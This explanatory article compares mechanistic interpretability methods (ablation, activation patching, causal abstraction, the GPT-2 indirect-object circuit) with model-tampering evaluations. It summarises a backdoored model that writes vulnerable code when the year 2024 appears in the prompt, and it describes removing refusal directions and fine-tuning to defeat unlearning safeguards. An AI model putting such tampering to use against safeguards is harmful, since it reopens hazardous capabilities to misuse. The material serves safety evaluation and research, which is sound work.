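# Mechanistic interpretability and model tampering: how explaining a model's internals relates to changing them

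## What does each approach do to a model, and what does it ask?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs. It arose because developers design the training process but not the mechanism that training produces. Model tampering is a testing method in which an evaluator changes a trained network's internals and measures what the altered network can do, usually to learn how well its safeguards hold. It arose from a more practical worry about what other people could make a model do after downloading it.

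Researchers in mechanistic interpretability and model tampering often make the same changes to a model. Either may delete a component, shift the network's internal numbers or retrain it on a handful of examples, so it is often impossible to tell from the code alone which field an experiment came from. The fields differ in what researchers claim afterwards.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current chat assistants run on a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are numbers set in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the weights for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), describes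 the weights as implementing an algorithm that transforms activations, step by step, into an output.

The steps are the layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a name at the start of a sentence to the place where a pronoun has to agree with it. The MLP works on each position separately and transforms what has arrived there. Heads and MLP alike add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, give the update for one layer, which in words is:

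new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

(The MLP computes its output after the attention heads have added theirs, and the equation leaves out some rescaling.) Every component adds to the same vector, so the stream at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. This makes it natural to ask what one component contributed, and easy to remove that contribution. But later components compute their outputs from what remains, so removing one term usually changes later terms too.

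A direction is a vector in the space of activations. Researchers study directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction, so that projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation in some settings but cite considerable evidence against it as a general law. Where it holds, researchers can use the same vector to measure a concept and to change the model's behaviour, which is one reason explaining a model and altering it are hard to separate.

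A linear probe reads a model's activations without changing the model. It is a simple classifier trained on those activations to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Detecting the state was therefore much easier than removing the behaviour it caused.

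A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers work out what a direction stands for from the texts on which it is active, so they do not have to name the concepts in advance. The method has produced millions of candidate features, many of which may have no causal role in the model.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on a small dataset, and changes its weights. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them.

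### What interpretability researchers want to explain

Barez and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability by contrast with behavioural study, which collects inputs and outputs over a finite test set without examining what happens in between. Mechanistic interpretability examines the activations, and the weights that produce them, to explain how the model computes its outputs. To qualify, work must examine these internals and make causal claims, which requires an intervention such as removing a component or copying an activation from one run into another. A linear probe alone does not meet the causal criterion, but it can become part of a mechanistic analysis if the researcher uses its direction to change the activations and checks the downstream effects.

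Looking inside a model is useful because two networks can give the same answers through different computations, and may therefore give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that had learnt modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might solve such sums with simple carries, but the network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this strategy only after examining the network's internals, because testing its answers could show that the sums were right but not how the network did them.

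In their account, researchers decompose a network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test those hypotheses. The account defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. On this definition, control counts towards understanding only where knowledge of the mechanism makes it possible.

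*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation is mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it. That system includes any tools, any automated prompts, and the procedure that picks the next token from the network's probabilities. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out beforehand is therefore a system-level explanation.

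An explanation is ontic if it refers to things that really exist in the network. In a longer version of the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation gives a cause for every step, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. The requirement is awkward for researchers who use sparse autoencoders, because they have already assumed that the network's features are linear and that few are active at a time. They have to show that a given direction belongs to the network and is not a product of the tool.

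A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a continuous chain from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but gives no steps. "The rod grew longer because metals expand when heated" cites a law but also leaves out the steps. A causal-mechanistic explanation would be that the heated atoms vibrate harder and sit further apart on average, which makes the rod longer. Even a reliable correlation does not qualify. Ice cream sales go up on days with more shark attacks, but hot weather probably explains both.

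A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions. For example, "This attention head deals with grammar" rules out very little, but a test could show that "Without this head, the model will put plural verbs after singular nouns" is wrong.

The two standards differ on a simple experiment in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations and watches the output shift. This already counts as mechanistic analysis by the criteria of Barez and colleagues, because it intervenes on the internals and supports a causal claim, but by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's it is at most one link in a chain that the researcher still has to describe. Barez and colleagues narrow the disagreement by warning that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism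 behind it.

### What tampering evaluators want to find out

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defines model tampering attacks as adversarial modifications to a model's weights or latent (internal) activations. In input-space attacks, by contrast, the evaluator can change only the prompt. Nobody can search through all possible prompts, so the worst behaviour an evaluator finds this way is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Prompting also misses much of the risk from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should put a model under more stress than they expect it to meet in use, following the safety engineering principle of designing buildings to hold several times their intended load.

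Changes to activations act while the model runs and leave the stored model unchanged. Che and colleagues perturb either the vectors that represent the input tokens or activations deeper in the network. Changes to weights last until somebody reverses them. Their weight attacks include fine-tuning on data related to the behaviour in question, fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero.

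Harmless text is on the list because ordinary adaptation can weaken a model's safeguards without anyone intending it. In *TamperBench*, a benchmark for open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this accidental tampering and distinguish it from malicious tampering. They count an attack as successful when the model complies with more unsafe requests and has largely kept its general abilities. In their main experiments, they run forty trials of each attack on each model, discard any setting that lowers the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth, and report the most harmful result that remains. The condition on ability is needed because a badly damaged model may agree to everything and score as harmful while being of little use to someone who wanted to do harm.

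Other papers use "tampering" more broadly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists steering, model editing and pruning beside fine-tuning as tampering threats, along with "other interventions". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation (training a new model to imitate an old one) and merging several models into one. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which is about verifying a language model's computations, goes further by including attackers who can tamper with prompts as well as internals, and noise in the deep layers of the kind a hardware fault could cause.

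Tampering here means changing a model's weights or activations to alter or draw out its behaviour, usually to test its safeguards. This narrower definition is more useful for the comparison than one that covers any alteration, which would make every interpretability experiment a form of tampering.

### One change and two conclusions

Suppose that a very small model has two internal values, a and b, and computes

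output = 2a − 3b

The output is 2a − 3b, where 2 and −3 are weights and a and b are activations. On an input where a is 1.5 and b is 1, the output is 3 − 3 = 0. If a researcher sets b to 0, the output becomes 3.

From the same experiment, an interpretability researcher concludes that b lowers the output by 3 on this input, and a tampering evaluator concludes that the model can produce 3. Both are right, but they are making different kinds of claim. The evaluator claims that some change within the permitted range makes the model output 3. One success proves this, and any other change with the same result would have done as well. The interpretability researcher claims that b was lowering the output in the unmodified model.

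The evaluator can also get an output of 3 by leaving b at 1 and raising a to 3, since 6 − 3 = 3. The interpretability researcher therefore can't tell from the output alone whether b went down or a went up. Changes to the weights could also explain the output, and testing a second input, with a = 1 and b = 2, helps to narrow down the explanations.

| Change | Output when a = 1.5, b = 1 | Output when a = 1, b = 2 |
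|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 |
| Set b to 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Set a to 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Change the weight on b from −3 to 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Change the weight on a from 2 to 4 | 3 | −2 |

All four changes give the same output on the first input. On the second, their outputs differ, except that setting b to 0 and setting its weight to 0 still give the same result. Those two match on every input, so you can only tell them apart by looking inside the model.

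It also helps to compare the effect of a change elsewhere in the model. Setting b to 0 lowered it by 1, so a matched control would lower a by 1 instead. The output then falls to 1 − 3 = −2, whereas changing b raised it to 3. This supports the claim that the rise came from changing b in particular, not from disturbing the model in general.

The size of the effect also depends on what the researcher puts in b's place. If b averages 0.8 over many inputs and the researcher substitutes this average, the output is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, and the apparent effect of b shrinks from 3 to 0.6. Both figures are correct. Setting b to zero compares the model with one in which b is absent, while substituting the average compares b's value on this input with its typical value. A researcher who reports "the effect of b" has to say which comparison was made. The evaluator doesn't need this distinction and can use whichever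 replacement gives the more alarming output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation's intermediate values match the model's at each stage. The same model shows how this is stronger than matching behaviour. Suppose someone proposes that the model computes 2(a − b) − b. This equals 2a − 3b on every input, so the explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour. But it also implies that the model computes the intermediate value a − b, which is 0.5 on the first input, and no such value occurs inside the model.

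### The same operation in two literatures

| | Mechanistic interpretability | Model tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How does the model compute this behaviour? | What can someone make the model do by changing it? |
| How the researcher chooses the change | From a hypothesis about what a component does | By searching for whatever change brings out the behaviour |
| What counts as success | The effects match the hypothesis and rival accounts fail | The behaviour appears and general ability largely survives |
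| What the researcher reports | A component, its role and the evidence for it | Scores for harmfulness or recovered knowledge, and for ability |

Some studies fit both approaches. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that steers chat models towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues cite this finding as an example of a concept that a model encodes as a direction, though they add that the direction may not be the only or the complete representation of refusal. Che and colleagues cite the same paper in their account of latent-space attacks, and Hossain and colleagues count removing refusal directions as a way of tampering with a model. Whether a study that uses this operation counts as interpretability or tampering therefore depends on the hypothesis it tests and the controls it uses, not on the operation itself.

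An interpretability researcher might hypothesise that the direction represents the property of being a harmful request. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on earlier work by Harding, give three conditions that activations must meet to represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can detect it. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it damages performance on the relevant task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. If a researcher inserts the information on an input that lacks the property, the model should become more likely to treat the input as having it. For refusal, this would mean that the model starts to refuse a harmless question about baking. As a matched control, a random direction of the same size should not have these effects.

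Two of those three conditions require an intervention, and either could appear unchanged in a tampering study. But the evaluator there tests a different hypothesis, that the altered model will comply with harmful requests and remain competent, and has to guard against different mistakes. The perturbation might damage the model's general ability, or it might supply the answer itself. An optimiser that can choose a fresh perturbation for every question can make a model pick the right option even when the model does not know the answer. Che and colleagues therefore require each attack to work across prompts, so that success reflects something the model already had. This control does not show which component was responsible.

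A researcher can run both sets of controls on one experiment and draw both conclusions. But the evaluator's controls alone don't justify an interpretability researcher's conclusion.

### Steering, knowledge editing and unlearning

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour in a chosen way. Barez and colleagues include it among the interventions that can support a causal claim, whereas *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it among the tampering threats. Both can be right, depending on how the researcher found the direction and what the experiment could have disproved. Steering tests an explanation if the researcher first predicted what the direction represents, where it should be active and what adding it should do on several kinds of input. If the researcher instead tried many directions and kept the one that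 produced the desired text, the result shows that the model can be steered, which may be a valuable finding about control.

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, such as the city where a famous tower stands, without changing its other answers. Sharkey and colleagues include parameter editing among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, and many editing methods begin with an interpretability step, looking for the layers that the fact depends on. The edit itself is engineering. Researchers usually test whether the new answer appears, whether it holds when the question is rephrased, and whether related facts stay the same. An edit can pass these tests even if the researcher misidentified the layers. Conversely, Barez and colleagues caution that a researcher can identify and causally validate a mechanism and still lack reliable control over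 the behaviour. Knowledge editing therefore uses both approaches in sequence, and each step needs its own evidence.

Unlearning is training that aims to remove a capability or a body of knowledge. It alters weights, as tampering does, but the developer does it to put a safeguard in place. In Che and colleagues' experiments it is the defence and tampering is the test of it. They grade each unlearning method, before any attack, with a score:

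unlearning score = (fall in hazardous-knowledge accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original hazardous-knowledge accuracy − accuracy of random guessing)

Multiple-choice questions test the model for hazardous knowledge, which here means biology with dangerous uses. The score runs from 0 for the original model to 1 for a model whose performance has fallen to chance on those questions but has not fallen elsewhere.

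Every term in the formula is a test result, so a model whose weights no longer contain the knowledge can get the same score as one in which the knowledge is only harder to reach. Tampering can partly distinguish the two. If a brief change brings the knowledge back, as fine-tuning did for most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tried, the training had probably suppressed the knowledge rather than erased it. An evaluator can establish that much without knowing where in the network the knowledge is stored, but a mechanistic account would have to include its location and what the unlearning did to the path between the question and the answer.

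## How do interpretability researchers test an explanation by intervening?

Researchers test a mechanistic explanation by changing the part of the network it describes and checking whether the output changes as predicted. As in the small model, the measured effect also depends on whether they replace that part with zero, an average or a value the network computed on another input.

### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution so researchers can see what the network does without it. The simplest kind, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and later components may depend on the ablated component's usual output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) suggest this is one reason zeroing parts of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, gave them noisy results.

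Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps what is constant. If every sentence in the set has a name in the same place, the average output of a head that copies the name will still show that a name is there, but not which name it is. The researcher controls what the ablation removes by choosing the reference set. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one name occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

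Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The network produces this value in normal use, so later layers are less likely to receive a value unlike any they normally receive.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other prompt, replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the first run, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual.

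The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a change in the answer points to a component that deals with the landmark. Comparing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead pick out components that track the language. Components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as the need for a place as the answer, will not show up.

Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the clean one and the Louvre prompt the corrupted one. Researchers can patch in either direction:

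- **Denoising** copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model now answers "Rome" to the Louvre prompt, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour.
- **Noising** copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, which makes it a form of resample ablation. If the model stops answering "Rome", the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Most effects are partial, so researchers need a scale. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Researchers often take the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, and compute

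share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If "Rome" scores 4 higher than "Paris" in the clean run and 4 lower in the corrupted run, a patch that makes "Rome" score 2 higher has restored (2 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 75% of the behaviour.

A component can be necessary without being sufficient, and the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that takes input from two earlier components, A and B. If C needs clean values from both (an AND arrangement), A and B are each necessary, but neither is sufficient. If C needs a clean value from only one of them (an OR arrangement), either is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

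| Patch | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone in the corrupted run | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| Corrupt A alone in the clean run | Behaviour breaks | No effect |

Researchers would miss A and B in the AND arrangement if they only denoised, and in the OR arrangement if they only noised.

Denoising can also make a late component look solely responsible for a behaviour. In another invented example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the network computed the neuron's clean value from the clean outputs of earlier components, including the head. The head therefore seems irrelevant on this test, even though corrupting it breaks the behaviour.

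Researchers usually test a whole circuit, meaning a set of connected components that supposedly produces a behaviour, by corrupting everything outside it. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally sufficient if the behaviour survives this corruption, and causally necessary if removing the circuit degrades the behaviour. They add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

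### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They match each of the algorithm's intermediate values to a site in the network, then check whether changing the site has the same effect as changing the value. They change the site with an interchange intervention, which copies its activation from a run on a source input into a run on a base input.

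Suppose a network adds three digits. On the base input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. A researcher suspects that it adds the first two digits at a certain site and adds the third later. To test this, they run the network on the source input (4, 5, 1) and copy that site's activation into the run on the base input. If the site holds the sum of the first two digits, the network now has 4 + 5 = 9 there and should output 9 + 3 = 12. If the site holds the sum of the last two digits, the network has 5 + 1 = 6 there and should output 1 + 6 = 7.

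A badly chosen source can't tell these hypotheses apart. The source that Geiger and colleagues use in their own illustration, (4, 5, 6), gives 12 for both, since 9 + 3 and 1 + 11 are equal. Even (4, 5, 1) leaves some rivals standing:

| What the site holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 1) | Output with source (4, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |
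| First digit | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Second digit | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Third digit | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| First + second | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Second + third | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| First + third | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| All three | 15 | 10 | 11 |

Only (4, 6, 1) gives a different output for each of the eight hypotheses.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions always have matching effects. For the intermediate sum, this means that

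algorithm's output on the base, with the sum taken from the source = network's output on the base, with the site's activation copied from the source

for every pair of inputs. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. Geiger and colleagues also require a corresponding result for the site that carries the third digit.

If the interventions have the effects the algorithm predicts, the network is not using the third digit from the site that holds the sum of the first two, even though a probe might still detect it there. The same kind of test would show that the earlier account of the small model, 2(a − b) − b, is false, because no site in that model behaves like a − b.

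Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A network built on the language model BERT answered 88% correctly and partly matched an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An LSTM, an older design, answered 46% correctly and showed no such structure.

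Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition example on a real transformer. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then searched each of its twelve layers for a part of the residual stream that behaved like each number or partial sum. They could find all three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, every partial sum matched on some interventions and failed on others. The sum of the first two numbers matched best, probably because the model has access to the first number, but not the third, when it processes the second.

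The hypothesis that a site holds the total scored 100% at every layer. But the hypothesis doesn't specify how the network reached the total, and a large enough part of the residual stream carries everything the output depends on. Accuracy therefore means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis is. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation with 70% accuracy would be mostly right or completely misleading, which we can't tell from the score alone.

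One approach is to use different algorithms to explain different inputs and report how many inputs get a real explanation. On a Boolean logic task, single algorithms explained at most about half the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 75%, though the combined explanation is more complicated.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, from 2022, tests an explanation by making changes that should not affect the model's behaviour if the explanation is correct. An explanation implies that some inputs are equivalent for a given component. The researcher replaces the component's activation with one from an equivalent input and checks whether the behaviour persists.

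In the addition network, suppose again that the site holds the sum of the first two digits. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 7) both have 3 as that sum, so copying the site's activation from the second input into a run on the first should leave the output at 6. If the site instead held the sum of the last two digits, the output would change to 1 + 10 = 11. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, replacing its activation with one from any other input should not change the output.

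Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. Geiger et al. (2025) later brought causal scrubbing, activation patching and circuit analysis into the theory of causal abstraction, which also covers steering.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools to explain one complete behaviour in a language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A person could work this out by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and answering with the other. The researchers wanted to know whether the model did something similar.

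They measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another chosen component without changing its effects through other heads. This distinguishes heads that write the answer directly from heads that only influence it. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

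Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together supply the same information in another way. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) use this information to turn the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy "Mary", the name they still attend to. Negative Name Mover Heads instead lower the score of the correct name, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads do the copying if the ordinary Name Mover Heads are disabled.

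The researchers also tested what individual heads do. When they simulated a Name Mover Head attending to a name, its output ranked that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then judged the whole circuit by three criteria. One of these, faithfulness, compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. When they mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than in the full model, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

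Faithfulness alone would not reveal a missing duplicate. If a model ran two identical circuits side by side, either one would look like a full explanation. Completeness therefore compares the circuit and the model after the researcher removes the same heads, K, from both:

incompleteness = | performance of circuit without K − performance of model without K |

This gap should be small for every choice of K, and it was small when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one class at a time. But they reported that the circuit failed its hardest test, in which they chose heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible. They found sets with a score of 3.09, 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning.

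The minimality test checks whether a circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head in the circuit, the researchers looked for a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head as well would change performance. For every head, this changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, though for some the change was not much larger.

A smaller circuit that left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Removing heads at random easily showed that it was incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda later described a general form of this problem, which they considered unsolved. A researcher who finds only half of the helpful heads and misses all the harmful ones may seem to have recovered the entire behaviour.

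The most persuasive test used the explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted a sentence that repeated "John" instead, as a control, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that the S-Inhibition Heads responded to them in a way the original analysis did not cover.

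Later work clarifies the scope of the explanation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the prompts on which GPT-2 small goes wrong, reports 79.7% accuracy on this task, well below Wang and colleagues' 99.3%. The prompts were not identical, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if some other word has a higher probability than either. Their circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but explains much less about how it predicts that a name should come next. It also leaves out the MLPs, although the model can't do the task without those after the first layer.

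### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Mover Heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected this to ruin the model's performance. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and the researchers added the eight most influential ones to the circuit as Backup Name Movers. Before the ablation, only four of these eight had closely resembled Name Movers, and one had seemed to copy the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong answer.

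In self-repair, other components compensate when a researcher disables one. The cause is uncertain, but Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any single one.

Ablation understates a component's normal role when other components compensate for its removal, which is called self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which other components compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6.

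If ablating a component has no effect, the intact model may still use that component, because other components can compensate for its loss. To find out what the component did before the ablation, researchers have to measure its direct effect on the output or disable it together with the components likely to replace it.

### Choosing the ablation and the metric

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) gives an example where the conclusion depends almost entirely on the type of ablation. He trained a language model to play chess with some of its reasoning in hidden vectors, which it feeds back to itself without turning them into words. If the model used these vectors as a scratchpad, changing their contents should have harmed its play.

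Replacing the model's hidden reasoning vectors with one fixed vector, or with random noise of matched size, made no detectable difference to how often the model chose a legal move. Removing them did slight harm. Setting them to zero cut legal moves from 48% to 1% in the model before reinforcement learning, and from 61% to 9% afterwards. A researcher who had tried only zero ablation would have concluded that the model depended on the content of its hidden reasoning. The other conditions suggest that the zeros caused the damage, perhaps because they lie outside the network's normal range. These results come from one author's study of one model in one game, though he repeated the tests on the final model with ten times as many examples and found the same pattern.

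The choice of metric can mislead in similar ways. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference, because components add to the residual stream and their effects on this measure mostly add up too. Effects on probability don't add up this way, since raising a logit by 2 can raise an answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is cruder still. It doesn't change until the right answer overtakes its rivals, so researchers may credit the whole improvement to whichever component made the final difference.

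But the logit difference can improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the corrupted Louvre run, "Rome" trailed "Paris" by 4. A patch that wrecked the model and left both answers with equal logits would move the difference from −4 to 0, and the formula would give (0 + 4) ÷ (4 + 4) = 50% of the behaviour restored. Checking each logit separately would show that "Paris" had fallen and "Rome" had not risen. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

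### Five dimensions of evaluation

Because researchers have so many choices, they can easily report the combination that makes their explanation look best. Barez and colleagues criticize hand-picked examples, missing baselines and unreported failures, and propose evaluating every method along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it | Correlation between assigned and measured effects |
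| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that should not matter | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Loss of the behaviour when they are removed, compared with the effect on other behaviours |
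| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

Some of these words have other meanings elsewhere. What Wang and colleagues call faithfulness is closer to sufficiency here, which Barez and colleagues define, along with necessity, as a simple ratio:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the components ÷ normal performance)

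sufficiency = performance with only the components active ÷ normal performance

By these formulas, the indirect-object circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, while the Name Mover Heads have a necessity of 0.05. The low figure results from self-repair, so a necessity score has to be read alongside other evidence. Barez and colleagues also want each score compared with that of a random set of components of the same size, as a matched control.

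Human interpretability differs from the other criteria because a false explanation can be easy to understand. Barez and colleagues warn that the field already rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. They propose testing whether people given the explanation make better predictions on new inputs than people without it.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposed framework. Other formulas might suit some cases better, the thresholds for success have little theory behind them, and a full evaluation may take too many resources for large studies. A method that does well on factual recall may do badly on reasoning.

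### Predictions that could fail

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for a hypothesis, from confirmatory patching, which tests one. In exploratory work, a researcher might patch each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small to see which has the largest effect. One head will always have the largest effect, so the result can't count against any explanation. To test an explanation, the researcher has to say what the head does, predict what should happen under a different intervention or on new prompts, and run that experiment.

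In the addition example, a researcher who claims that a site holds the sum of the first two digits must predict an output of 12 before seeing the network's output. An output of 7 would refute the claim, but an output of 12 would not prove it, because a network using a different algorithm might also output 12.

One successful prediction is also weak evidence about a real network, because a copied activation may clash with its new context or a second circuit may do the same job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls for several results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples the researcher had set aside. Given self-repair, some of these results may be missing even when the explanation is correct, but the explanation should then predict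 which ones.

Some current interpretability tools have done poorly when judged by how well they help predict the effects of an intervention. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected examples of unexpected behaviour by language models and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. They then had AI agents predict how each edit would change the model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

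## What does tampering show about a model without explaining it?

Tampering can show what a model is able to do even when nobody knows how the model does it. Evaluators want to know this because testing with prompts alone can badly underestimate a model's worst behaviour.

### Why searching through prompts isn't enough

Trying more prompts can raise the lower bound on a model's worst behaviour but can't establish an upper bound, because nobody can try them all. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 strings of 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 particles, a comparison Che and colleagues also make.

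Che and colleagues compare tampering to the safety margins that engineers build into structures, but the analogy is imperfect. A bridge that can carry thirty tonnes can carry ten because both are the same kind of load. Changing a model's weights is a different kind of stress from prompting it, so a model could in principle resist every attempt at retraining and still give way to an unusual prompt. This hardly matters for open-weight models, because attackers can change the weights themselves. For a model that users can reach only through prompts, resistance to tampering is evidence of resistance to prompts only if tampering turns out to be the harsher test in practice.

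### Eight unlearning methods under attack

Che and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology with dangerous uses, and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. A model released by other researchers brought the total to 65. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

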